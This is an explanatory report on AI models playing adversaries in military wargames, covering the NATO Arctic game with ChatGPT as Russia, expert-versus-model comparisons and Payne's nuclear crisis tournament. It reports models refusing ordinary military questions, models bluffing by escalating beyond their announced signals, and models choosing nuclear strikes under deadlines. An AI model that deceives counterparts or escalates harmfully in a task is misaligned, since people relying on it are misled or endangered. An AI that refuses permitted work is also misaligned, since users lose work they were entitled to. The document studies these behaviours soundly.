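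CSIS concludes that the game showed "how effective a trained agent can be at mimicking Beijing", but reports no test of this. Its evidence is that the agent's moves resembled real Chinese operations. The attack on the ports recalled Volt Typhoon, a Chinese-backed group that got into American transport and energy systems, and the attack on IT companies recalled another group, Silk Typhoon. Both groups are so well known that their operations were probably among the 150 used to build the agent. If so, the resemblance shows that the agent used its sources, but not that it can predict what Beijing would do next.

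CSIS could test the claim by withholding some operations from the agent and checking whether it comes up with something similar. It could also play the same game with an ordinary model that had never seen the material, to see how much the 150 operations added. Even a good result would cover only the operations that defenders had caught, a limit similar to that of the "validated threat" that Sandoz criticised.

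The game may have worked well as a lesson for members of Congress. They had to leave something undefended and then watch an opponent attack it, and an agent that only played the token game competently could give them that experience. But CSIS also recommended that Congress test parts of its bills against such an agent while drafting them, and that use depends much more on whether the agent behaves like Beijing.

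### Opponents that learn by playing

Some AI adversaries don't use a language model. An article on DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes training a program by giving it the legal moves and letting it play repeatedly, so that it learns which moves tend to lead to good results. This method is called reinforcement learning, or self-play when the program plays against itself.

A strong recent example is Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, a simple, chess-like military board game in which each player has 40 pieces and hides their types from the opponent. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. One neural network plays against itself and gradually shifts towards moves that lead to wins. A second network learns from those games to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move in a real match, Ataraxos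 generates several likely arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out the possible moves against each, and adjusts its choice based on the results.

It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, even though he could study its play between games and it could not adapt to his. Training cost only a few thousand dollars, partly because a purpose-built simulator could process millions of moves a second. Sokota and colleagues think the same approach could work for many other problems if someone can build a fast and accurate simulator.

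Stratego's rules are complete, so its simulator is accurate by definition. A simulator of naval combat is an estimate of how ships and missiles behave, and a program that plays millions of games in it will learn its errors too. A self-taught program commanding Red in Millennium Challenge would probably have discovered that some of Blue's missiles could not stop air-launched ones in the simulation, and built its campaign around that flaw. Nobody has a simulator worth learning from for the political side of a crisis, such as whether an ally will honour its promises.

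Programs of this kind also learn to win rather than to fight like a particular navy. They resemble Rielage's skilled officers, while giving a language model a persona is an attempt to make it play the specialist.

The Marine Corps is trying out a skilled AI opponent in its "Mindgame" tournament, scheduled for 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that service members, government civilians and defence contractors could apply to play against an AI from the company Strategy Robot, in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier groups. The Marines' announcement says that the AI uses "computational game-theory techniques" and adapts as the game goes on, which sounds closer to Ataraxos than to Snow Globe. Players use a language model only afterwards, to help them discuss their mistakes.

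The tournament uses Command Professional Edition, a commercial combat simulation. Marine Corps Gazette's *Wargaming with Command Professional Edition* describes how a game normally works. Human Blue and Red cells write plans, and an operator enters them, runs the battle in accelerated time and makes changes when the players ask. In Mindgame, the AI replaces the human red cell. People still choose the scenario, the forces on each side and what counts as winning.

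### Who uses them in late 2026

The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's November 2025 experiment, *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*, tested language models in nearly every wargame role, including playing one of the sides. In the first phase, AI played the whole game alone. It told a coherent story but made what the Centre calls "critical procedural failures". People joined in the second phase. The AI taught the rules well but was worse at applying them accurately. Before the third phase, the designers rewrote the rules in a structured format, and the AI followed them much better.

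The centre's summary includes no scores, but the pattern is a useful warning that an AI adversary can describe a convincing campaign while moving ships it doesn't have. A sponsor who reads only the story may not notice. The pattern also shows that people can fix some of these errors without a better model.

Other military users have mostly given AI supporting jobs. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that a few of the college's seminars used language models to speed up adjudication. Magnuson (2026) reports that NATO has used AI on a small scale to help organise a major exercise. In the first joint game between IQT and the CIA, in April 2025, six people each chose an AI assistant with a set temperament, such as Pacifist or Aggressor. Three-quarters of survey respondents said the assistant had suggested an option they had not considered.

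*Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education* (Garinet and Murphy, 2026, *The Defence Horizon Journal*) proposes AI-generated adversaries for training young officers. Some professional wargamers already use them. In Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), a practitioner thinks that models can now play "a decent (not perfect) Red cell", and that this has become fairly normal for people who have put in the time, though a year or so earlier it was mostly demonstrations. The practitioner sees the biggest change as the ability to run a scenario thousands of times before any human plays it.

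In November 2025 the US Air Force asked companies for systems in which AI agents would represent "every entity" in a game and could play against people or one another. A year later Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said in a talk that the department's tools for exploring Blue's options "apply equally well" to Red, and that it planned to use them for both (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He also hoped to build personas of commanders, which might bring some of the fog of war into games.

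Using one set of tools for both sides could make them as alike as the two sides in the Chinese navy's games. Niewood seems aware of this risk, and said that adversaries "may think differently than we do". But if the same model plays both sides, any difference will have to come from the personas, documents and objectives that the Air Force gives each side.

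## Does an AI adversary behave like the state it plays?

The most detailed public test is the Arctic game of November 2025, in which ChatGPT played Russia against NATO officers. Afterwards the officers and four outside experts on Russia judged how closely its moves resembled Russia's behaviour. They recognised its methods as Russian, but the experts thought it played more calmly than Russia would. An officer could learn from it how Russia might try to divide the alliance, but not how far Russia might go.

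### ChatGPT as Russia

The game began with a Russian drilling platform anchored near Svalbard, a group of Norwegian islands in the Arctic, in waters where Norway claims the sole right to drill. Ships of Russia's Northern Fleet guarded it, and NATO had to work out whether it was a commercial venture or a military move. The fifteen officers came from twelve NATO countries and had thirty minutes on each of the five turns to agree on a response by majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing, though individual countries could still act.

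ChatGPT then produced a single decision for the whole Russian state. The National Security Institute used an off-the-shelf model, already a generation old, that Wolfe calls ChatGPT 4.0. A gamemaster checked its moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

The designers put a simple theory of Russian decision-making into the prompt. ChatGPT had to weigh the views of several institutions, including the foreign and defence ministries and the intelligence services, with the Putin regime counting most. An escalation penalty discouraged risky moves by averaging the dangers of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. The institutions' weights could shift during play. The defence ministry's rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry's rose by the same amount if the diplomatic backlash grew.

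### Moves that divided the allies

When Norway tried to board and inspect the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way. It also protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. Some officers wanted to keep pressing, while others feared that NATO would lose the public argument. ChatGPT also invented a false but plausible-sounding legal basis for Russia's presence, and the officers had to debate how to answer it.

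This was good practice for an alliance that has to agree quickly, even if Moscow would have acted differently. Wolfe goes further and treats the dilemmas as the kind a human red team would produce. Nobody can check this, because no human red team played the same game.

The nearest comparison is a June 2026 game with a similar scenario, in which a NATO research group played out simultaneous Russian operations in Svalbard and Estonia. Small Wars Journal's *One Game Can't Answer the Arctic Question* (2026) reports that its red team also tried to split the alliance while staying below the threshold of Article 5, the treaty's promise of collective defence. But because this red team was part of a NATO project, the resemblance may only show that ChatGPT and Western analysts picture Russia the same way. That would not be surprising, since ChatGPT learned partly from what such analysts write.

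A model can also follow history more closely than the events of the game. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran with AI players, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. An AI that plays present-day Russia by repeating the country's recent methods will look realistic to experts, because they know those methods well, but it will be least useful when the real Russia tries something new.

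### A calm and efficient Kremlin

ChatGPT never made a nuclear threat, ordered aggressive flights close to NATO forces, or used the private messages between leaders that Russia has often relied on in crises. One expert described it as logical and measured, and said these qualities are not always associated with the Kremlin. Another said that Russia often treats escalation as a repeated game of chicken, and saw little of this in ChatGPT's play. In the experts' view, Russian leaders take risks because they expect the West to back down, and will accept heavy material losses to avoid humiliation. Russia has swung between restraint and sudden, disproportionate action, while ChatGPT raised the pressure in small, regular steps.

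Some players felt these steps had been decided in advance. ChatGPT responded to NATO by switching between ships, oil, law and propaganda, but the overall pressure seemed to keep rising whatever NATO did.

ChatGPT's Russia was calmer than the real one and also better organised. All the parts of the state acted together every turn, without the supply problems, corruption and misleading reports that hamper real Russian operations.

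The adversary's calmness is the more dangerous error for a planner. One who had seen only this game might conclude that if NATO boarded a Russian platform, it would lose some oil and get a week of bad press. If Moscow might really fire on the boarding party, the game has left out the risk the planner most needed to know about.

However, the experts may have expected too much drama. The game covered a few days at most, and a real Russian government could also avoid mentioning nuclear weapons that early in a drilling dispute. Five turns are too few to show that ChatGPT would never have mentioned them.

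Some of the errors were factual. ChatGPT offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland, and the gamemaster missed the mistake when checking. ChatGPT also declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform under the 1974 convention on safety at sea, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones.

The second error is harder to judge than the first. It looks like the same invented legal claim that Wolfe praises elsewhere for dividing the allies, and a Russian lawyer might well misquote a convention on purpose. A human red player could have told control whether the misquotation was a ploy or a mistake, but ChatGPT's short explanations mostly described what each move achieved, not why it had chosen that move over others. The experts considered this lack of reasons a major weakness. It also meant the officers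 could not practise working out what Russia intended, which is a large part of handling a real crisis.

### How much was the prompt?

Wolfe is unusually open about the prompt's gaps, which makes it possible to sort the failures by their likely cause.

| What went wrong | What the designers had written | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear threats or brinkmanship | A penalty for escalation, and nothing about anger or humiliation | Prompt, perhaps also model |
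| No trace of Putin's personal style | The largest weight for his regime, but no description of him | Both |
| Little aggressive covert action | Two intelligence services, but not the military one, the GRU | Prompt |
| No clear goal | No stated goal | Prompt |
| No delays, corruption or confusion | Nothing, because they expected the model to supply these | Both |
| Gas for Poland | Nothing | Model |

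The designers' penalty for escalation caused much of the calm. ChatGPT avoided escalating, much as the doves and hawks in Snow Globe had followed their instructions.

The small adjustments to the weights could hardly have made it change course. In an invented example, the defence ministry has a weight of 0.2 and all the other institutions together have 0.8. The ministry gives a bold move 10 points and a cautious one 2, while the others give the bold move 2 points and the cautious one 6:

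bold: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6

cautious: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.2

Then NATO attacks, and the ministry's weight rises to 0.3:

bold: 0.3 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6

cautious: 0.3 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.4

The cautious move is still better, because with these numbers NATO would have to attack three times before the bold move came out ahead, and the escalation penalty would delay that further. It is also uncertain whether ChatGPT did this arithmetic, since the rules were in its prompt and a language model can treat a number there as a vague hint.

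But the prompt doesn't explain everything. ChatGPT's training text must have included a great deal about Putin, the GRU and the Russian army's supply problems. A human specialist on Russia would have brought these up without being asked, but ChatGPT mostly did not. Wolfe suspects that models trained on a broad range of writing default to reasonable, consensus-style answers. Developers' safety training may also contribute, since *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) found that many public models declined ordinary military questions.

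The institute could easily test these explanations because it recorded both sides' moves. It could give NATO's opening moves to the same model without the escalation penalty, then to a newer model with the penalty, and ask the experts to compare the results. If Russia became bolder without the penalty, the penalty would explain most of its earlier caution. This result is quite likely, because in League and Dawson's border dispute a new objective for Red changed the play far more than new weapons did.

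### Experts and models in the same game

The best-known comparison between models and human experts is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). It gave the same crisis to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now obsolete. The experts and the models never played against each other.

In the game, an American carrier group faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, players advised the president on when the group could fire and how it could use a new AI weapon. By the second move, the president had used the weapon, and it had malfunctioned and killed some of the militia. The players then recommended what to do next. Across the two moves, they could choose from 21 actions. In the models' games, one model wrote a discussion among six imaginary players and then gave the team's decision.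 Each version of the experiment had 80 such games.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 did so for 10, and GPT-4o for 9. People usually summarise this as agreement on about half the actions. "About as often" means the difference was not statistically significant, so a larger experiment would probably have found fewer matches. GPT-3.5, the oldest and weakest model, matched the experts best, so better models did not necessarily play more like people.

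Whether the models were more or less aggressive than the teams of human experts depended on the model and on whether it wrote out a discussion before answering. Without a discussion, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts. A discussion brought them closer, but it raised GPT-4o's aggression above the experts'.

The simulated players gave short statements and hardly argued, even when told that they had to reach an agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". An AI red cell made up of several such characters would have nobody to object to a bad plan.

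In the result that matters most for playing an enemy, Lamparth and colleagues found that describing everyone on the team as a strict pacifist, or everyone as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference in either move for any of the three models. Varying the players' ages, genders and careers didn't significantly change the choices either.

Snow Globe's doves and hawks, by contrast, played very differently from each other. This is probably because Snow Globe's personas specified national leaders' aims, whereas Lamparth and colleagues described the people around the table, who were all playing American officials with the same orders from the same president. The models may have given a player's role as an official more weight than a description of that player as a sociopath. A designer who wants a reckless enemy would therefore do better to write the recklessness into the leader's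 aims than into a biography.

However, every player in this experiment, human or model, played the American side, and a script determined China's behaviour. Playing like an American expert is a good quality in a model that advises Blue, but in a red cell it would be mirror-imaging.

### Newer models play China and Russia

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, March 2026) tested six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, and this time some of the players were hostile states. It used four exercises that graduate students at American universities had already played, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. They did this twice in every exercise except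 the wildfire.

In the first round, Gemini made the same choice as the students 34 times out of 63, and Grok, the model that agreed least, did so 16 times. In the second round, the models matched the students' choices between 7 and 15 times out of 45.

In the second round, the models agreed with the students 16% to 33% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. A random pick would match a third of the time with three options and a sixth of the time with six. Agreement was highest for the wildfire and lowest for the Arctic.

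The design may explain part of the drop. The students discussed the results of the first round before they chose again. Under the prompt that Solopova and colleagues print, the models had to give their moves for both rounds in one answer, which suggests that they chose their second moves without knowing how the first had turned out.

One prompt also covered every country. It cast the model as an experienced analyst at a big think tank and had it decide for all the actors in turn. No model was told to play Russia, so the results are better evidence of how models predict states will behave than of how well models can play a state.

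The prompt may also have influenced the tone. All six models explained their moves mostly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, and rarely mentioned rivalry or power openly, which is how think-tank analysts write. Solopova and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the explanations. Its most common category, covering about a third of them, combined avoiding escalation with deterring an opponent, so an explanation for sending warships to frighten a neighbour could be put in the same category as one for proposing talks.

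The models' actions were harsher than their explanations sounded. All six, like the students, picked significantly harsher actions in the second round than in the first, perhaps because the second menus offered harsher options. Still, an AI adversary that describes a blockade in terms of regional stability could seem milder to players than its moves are.

The students are a weak standard because they had read only a short briefing on the country they were playing. Matching them would not have made a model playing China behave more like the Chinese state.

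### Would a fuller character help?

Wolfe's main remedy is to give the AI a more detailed character to play. Future versions should include a profile of the leader, covering his tolerance for risk, what provokes him and how he sends signals, along with named officials with biographies. A humiliation might then make the simulated Russia much more willing to take risks.

Longer, more elaborate personas can behave more alike than short ones, as Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found across several models in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* They studied how well models imitate large groups of ordinary people, so this does not prove that a long profile of Putin would fail. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists "role collapse" among five ways that a free-form wargame with language models can go wrong. A designer should at least check that a model given a three-page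 profile of Putin behaves differently from one given a single line about him, and from one given a three-page profile of Xi.

Personas can also have too strong an effect. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) tested groups of four AI agents in strategic games and shows that a role can lead agents to ignore the game's rewards and do whatever fits the part. An AI Putin affected this way might threaten nuclear war every turn because the character is famous for such threats, and the experts would probably like this Russia no better than the calm one.

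A detailed profile also has the same weakness as Snow Globe's short ones. If the designers write that humiliation makes Putin reckless, the game will show that it is dangerous to humiliate Putin, without adding any evidence for it. (A sponsor could also write the profile to get the enemy it wants.)

An AI adversary's behaviour also depends on which model plays it. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises in which models were very quick to use nuclear weapons, each company's model had a recognisable style. Payne saw striking parallels with an earlier tournament of nearly 32,000 decisions, in which players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or exploit each other. In that tournament, Google's Gemini had been ruthless, OpenAI's models had kept cooperating even with opponents who exploited them, and Anthropic's Claude had been flexible. Newer versions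 may behave differently, but if these styles last, a team that chooses a supplier for its AI red cell is also choosing part of the enemy's temperament, probably without meaning to.

The language of the prompt could also affect how a model plays a state. League and Dawson cite research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who found that models prompted in the language of a country with a tightly controlled press give answers friendlier to its government. Nobody has shown that this affects moves in a wargame. But if a designer prompts a model in Russian to get a more authentic Russia, the model might instead play the country as Russian state television portrays it, only ever responding to provocation.

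For these reasons, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of a simulated dispute over Greenland, gives the most careful description of what such games measure. It treats its results as a property of each model combined with each role prompt, and "not as a property of any state". The study had no human players for comparison either.

### Are human players any better?

People who play an enemy also get it wrong, as they did in a game the same institute ran in December 2023 with the roles reversed. GPT-4 played the United States and people played China. In the scenario, described in *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024), an American destroyer broke down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese forces stopped other American ships from helping it. GPT-4 and a group of people separately played the American officials handling the crisis, each against the same team playing China.

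The human officials threatened force, launched cyber operations, imposed wide sanctions and escorted merchant ships through the strait. GPT-4 preferred high-level diplomacy and tried to limit the confrontation. China backed down when it faced the officials, but when it faced GPT-4 it attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for invading Taiwan.

This game is weak evidence about how China would behave, including whether firmness deters it, just as the Arctic game is weak evidence about Russia. The China team was made up of the institute's staff, and Jaffer and Jones suspect mirror-imaging because the players were Americans. Players who believe that China respects strength will play it that way. The team also played each version only once and was present for parts of the human officials' discussions.

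In a 2023 game, GPT-4 kept nearly the same priorities throughout, while the human players moved from immediate provocations to larger strategic questions. This resembles the later complaint about predictable pressure. GPT-4 did change one tactic late in the game, signalling that it might escalate, but nobody could explain the change.

Americans who play Red tend to bring an American officer's habits with them. When ChatGPT played Russia in the Arctic, it used Russian methods, but with a general caution not typical of any particular country or navy. Both kinds of player make the enemy more restrained, but a sponsor who knows that Red is an American submarine captain can guess what to discount, which is harder with ChatGPT.

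Human players may also be too ordinary. Tech Brew's *ChatGPT likes to fight. For military AI researchers, that's a problem* quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, the Hoover historian of the Sigma games and a co-author of the study with 214 experts, who was more interested in outliers than in typical players because "Putin is not like the majority of my players". A model's most likely answer is not an outlier either. Researchers could run the model a thousand times and study the strangest games, which they could not do with a human red cell, but those games would not necessarily show how Russia would behave.

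Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever play a matrix game, in which players argue for what they want to happen, as a professional does. A model has no grudge against the person running the game, does not forget things as people do, and draws on far more information than the best-informed expert. Some of this is really a point in the model's favour, since a colonel's grudge against the organiser reveals nothing about Moscow. Forgetting and not knowing are different, because real leaders do both. (Judging by the Polish gas, an excess of knowledge was not ChatGPT's main problem.)

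Stephen Worman and Bryan Rooney of RAND make the more serious objection in Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?* (2025). Even an expert human red cell differs from the real enemy, and a machine adds another layer of difference. Players may also end up learning about machines instead of the enemy. There was a small sign of this in the Arctic game, where some officers felt constant pressure because ChatGPT answered so fast, while a real Russian government would need time to meet before responding.

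The next experiment should have Russia specialists play the Arctic game against a similar group of officers, with the same information and limits as ChatGPT had. Experts could then read both sets of Russian moves without knowing which came from people. This would show whether ChatGPT is worse than the people it might replace, though only in the opinion of Western experts.

Testing a model against the state itself is harder but possible. Researchers could give the model a description of the first few days of a crisis that began after its training ended, then compare its next moves with what the government did. The model could not repeat the answer from its training data, as it did with Napoleon. One crisis would prove little, but a few dozen, with human specialists making predictions from the same descriptions, would be better evidence than any study so far.

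## Why do AI players escalate in some wargames and not in others?

ChatGPT played a restrained Russia in the Arctic game, but researchers had worried for nearly two years that AI players would escalate. The worry began with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each game, eight copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for fourteen days. Each country could take up to three actions a day from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack, and another model described what happened. The countries armed steadily, even in games that began without an attack. Their average escalation was higher on the last day than on the first, though usually not by a statistically significant amount.

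GPT-4 and Claude 2 used no nuclear weapons in the main experiment, and nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. For GPT-4-Base the figure was about 7%, and its stated reason in one case was "We have it! Let's use it." Companies normally train a model further using people's ratings of its answers, partly to make it less harmful, but GPT-4-Base had not had this training.

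Two years later, a tournament between newer models produced nuclear strikes in almost every game.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the tournament and described it in *AI Arms and Influence* in February 2026. The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer versions have since replaced all three. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

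The two sides were invented states modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha, always the aggressor, had 1,944 nuclear warheads and a cautious, image-conscious president. State Beta had 347 warheads, far more troops and an unpredictable premier.

Each turn, the model first assessed the situation, including how far it could trust its opponent's word, and then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose a signal (what it announced it would do) and an action (what it did), which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's choice before making its own.

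The models chose from 30 actions, which were described to them only in words. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to where they had started. Eleven applied pressure without nuclear weapons, and ten ranged from announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to destroying the enemy's capital.

The program then compared the two actions. The side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Any nuclear-level action also had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally ending up one to three rungs higher than the model chose. Only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games.

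The models bluffed without being told to. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but when it took an action in the middle of the escalation ladder, around the first use of nuclear weapons, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 attributed the mismatch to poor self-control and did not consider that it might be deliberate. Payne calls this projection, which in a human red cell would be called mirror-imaging.

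AI players used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, in about 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike, the kind aimed at cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident pushed a slightly lower choice to the top of the escalation ladder.

Nuclear threats also did little to calm the opponent, which de-escalated only about a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level action.

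In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times.

### What the 95% does and doesn't mean

If 95% means 20 games out of 21, the one exception was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself. It ran for the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond talking about nuclear weapons.

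With so few games, the underlying rate could be some way from 95%. A standard method for estimating the plausible range, the Wilson interval, gives:

20 ÷ 21 = 0.952

middle of the range: (0.952 + 1.96² ÷ 42) ÷ (1 + 1.96² ÷ 21) = 0.882

margin: 1.96 × √(0.952 × 0.048 ÷ 21 + 1.96² ÷ 1,764) ÷ (1 + 1.96² ÷ 21) = 0.109

0.882 − 0.109 = 0.773 and 0.882 + 0.109 = 0.991

This result is consistent with nuclear use in anywhere from 77% to 99% of games if the same models played the same tournament many times. Even the low end of that range is high, but the range reflects only chance within this design, so it doesn't estimate how likely an AI player is to use nuclear weapons in a different wargame.

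Payne's count of nuclear use may also be a little high. The study treats every rung of the escalation ladder from a limited nuclear strike upwards as tactical use, but two of the higher rungs are only threats. On three occasions a state threatened a strategic strike before anybody had used a nuclear weapon. If no strike followed in those games, the number of games with an actual strike would fall to 17.

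The length of the games matters more. Six of the 30 options sat at or above the first nuclear strike, or one in five. An average game lasted about 16 turns, with two players, so it contained about 31 choices. Suppose the players had picked options out of a hat:

chance that a game has no choice at that level: 0.8³¹ ≈ 0.001

Players choosing at random would have crossed the line in 999 games out of 1,000, because one choice in a long game is enough. The models' rate of 95% is therefore less shocking than it sounds. Random players would also have made about 170 concessions in 650 choices, whereas the models made none. The lack of concessions is the stranger result, though it got less attention.

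### When the clock is running

Nine of the games had no deadline and could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns at the latest, and the side with more territory at that point won. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, they won as follows:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
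| Gemini | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Most of this reversal came from GPT-5.2, whose average level of escalation on Payne's scale more than doubled when there was a deadline. Claude's and Gemini's averages hardly changed. GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

In one game, the side that held more ground after turn 15 would get all of the disputed mineral deposits. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that a nuclear strike was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. In another game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that it was losing its nerve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

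The games with deadlines also had more frightening stories, so this is weaker evidence about deadlines than it looks. One briefing told each side that its opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another said that losing meant the end of the nation and that "all options must be considered". A model that used nuclear weapons after reading such a briefing was doing roughly what it recommended. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

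But the briefings did not fully determine how the AI players behaved. Claude won one game in which it was told that an attack was imminent but began by pulling its forces back, because the intelligence had significant gaps.

### A game in which the models found a way out

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had read both studies and expected their own AI players to escalate. Instead, the players in their wargame, a border dispute, avoided war until the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

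The first version did include some nuclear demonstrations, meant as warnings. The second, in which Red had extra tactical nuclear weapons, did not include even those.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. That is enough to show that their game differs from Payne's, because even at the bottom of the plausible range, three peaceful games in a row would be unlikely:

(1 − 0.77)³ ≈ 0.012, or about one chance in 80

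League and Dawson's results aren't enough to show why AI players escalate in some wargames and not in others. Their players had no set goals in the first two versions of the game and no menu of actions in any version, and League and Dawson say they don't know which change mattered. They also don't say whether Red kept its extra weapons in the third version. If it did, the nuclear use may have depended on both the weapons and the order.

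### Did the models learn it from books?

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) attribute escalation to the text that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been written about ending a nuclear war after the first few strikes, or about accepting defeat to avoid a general nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because threats deter only if the other side believes them. Officials mostly voice their doubts in private meetings, the records of which are not in the models' training data. Rivera and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation involving writing on international relations.

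One experiment supports the idea that the text a model was trained on affects whether it escalates. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in the same crisis, with the same rules and goals, and changed only the language of the prompt. The models recommended fewer nuclear strikes in Japanese, perhaps because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons presumably dwells more on what they did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. However, safety training may also work better in some languages than in others. The result may also not carry over to most of the crises a red cell would play, because only one side in this one had nuclear weapons.

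Training text cannot fully explain why models escalate in some games and not in others. GPT-5.2 was trained on the same books when it played 40 quiet turns and when it used nuclear weapons against a deadline. The models in the border dispute were presumably trained on them too. At most, the text sets an initial tendency to escalate, which the game then raises or lowers.

The training a model receives after learning from its initial body of text also seems to matter. Payne suspects that training on people's ratings taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, but as a high threshold rather than a ban, so enough pressure can overcome it. Panda and Reddie describe this as a hypothesis about why models become keen to escalate, which is nearly the reverse. Nobody outside OpenAI can check Payne's explanation, but it fits the earlier result for GPT-4-Base, which had not received this training and was by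 far the most willing model to use nuclear weapons.

### Did the game tell them to?

In Payne's tournament, the side that escalated further gained ground, so a state that conceded lost territory unless its opponent conceded more. A nuclear exchange destroyed much of both armies, but victory depended almost entirely on territory, and a state could win outright after using nuclear weapons. The models did not see the numbers behind the escalation ladder, but they saw the result of every turn. The lack of concessions is easier to understand given that conceding was nearly always a losing move and the score did not reward a state for avoiding a catastrophe.

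Objectives had some effect in the older study too. When Rivera and colleagues removed the countries' goals from the prompt, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 showed no significant change, but they had taken almost no violent actions to begin with. The countries also kept their histories of rivalry, which imply goals even when the prompt doesn't state any.

Wording can affect escalation even when an AI player's goal stays the same. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asked models to choose responses to nuclear scenarios, then repeated the questions with added phrases, including some that described the threat as existential. The share of DeepSeek's choices that were nuclear threats or strikes rose from about 16% to 24%. Claude's share rose from 9.6% to 10.7%, which could have been chance. The effect of a dramatic briefing may therefore depend on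 which model plays the adversary.

### Menus, last turns and dice

A model that picks its moves from a menu sees a nuclear strike listed on every turn, alongside sanctions and border patrols. A model that writes its own moves has to come up with the idea of a strike itself. This could explain why the players in the border dispute were calmer, but it doesn't fit well with the 2024 study, in which models also chose from a menu and launched very few nuclear strikes. Both menu games offered peaceful options. The main difference may be that the 2024 game had no winner, whereas the tournament had a score and two players, each of whom could gain only at the other's expense.

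The evidence on deadlines is better, because one experiment changed nothing else. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models played a simple game of war and peace, with 80 games for each version:

| Version | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Basic game | 65% |
| More than two powers | 81% |
| Players may send messages | 42.5% |
| Players know the game lasts exactly ten rounds | 100% |

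Game theorists would expect the last result. In the final round, players have no future rounds to keep the peace for. Each player knows this, so they have little reason to keep the peace in the round before, and so on back to the start. The war in this game was abstract, so the result shows that a known ending makes models more aggressive, but not that it makes them use nuclear weapons.

The same study gives a reason not to describe all of a company's models as hawks or doves. GPT-5 was the most warlike player in the study, and 96% of its games ended in war. GPT-5.2, a close relative, was the most passive player in Payne's games without a deadline.

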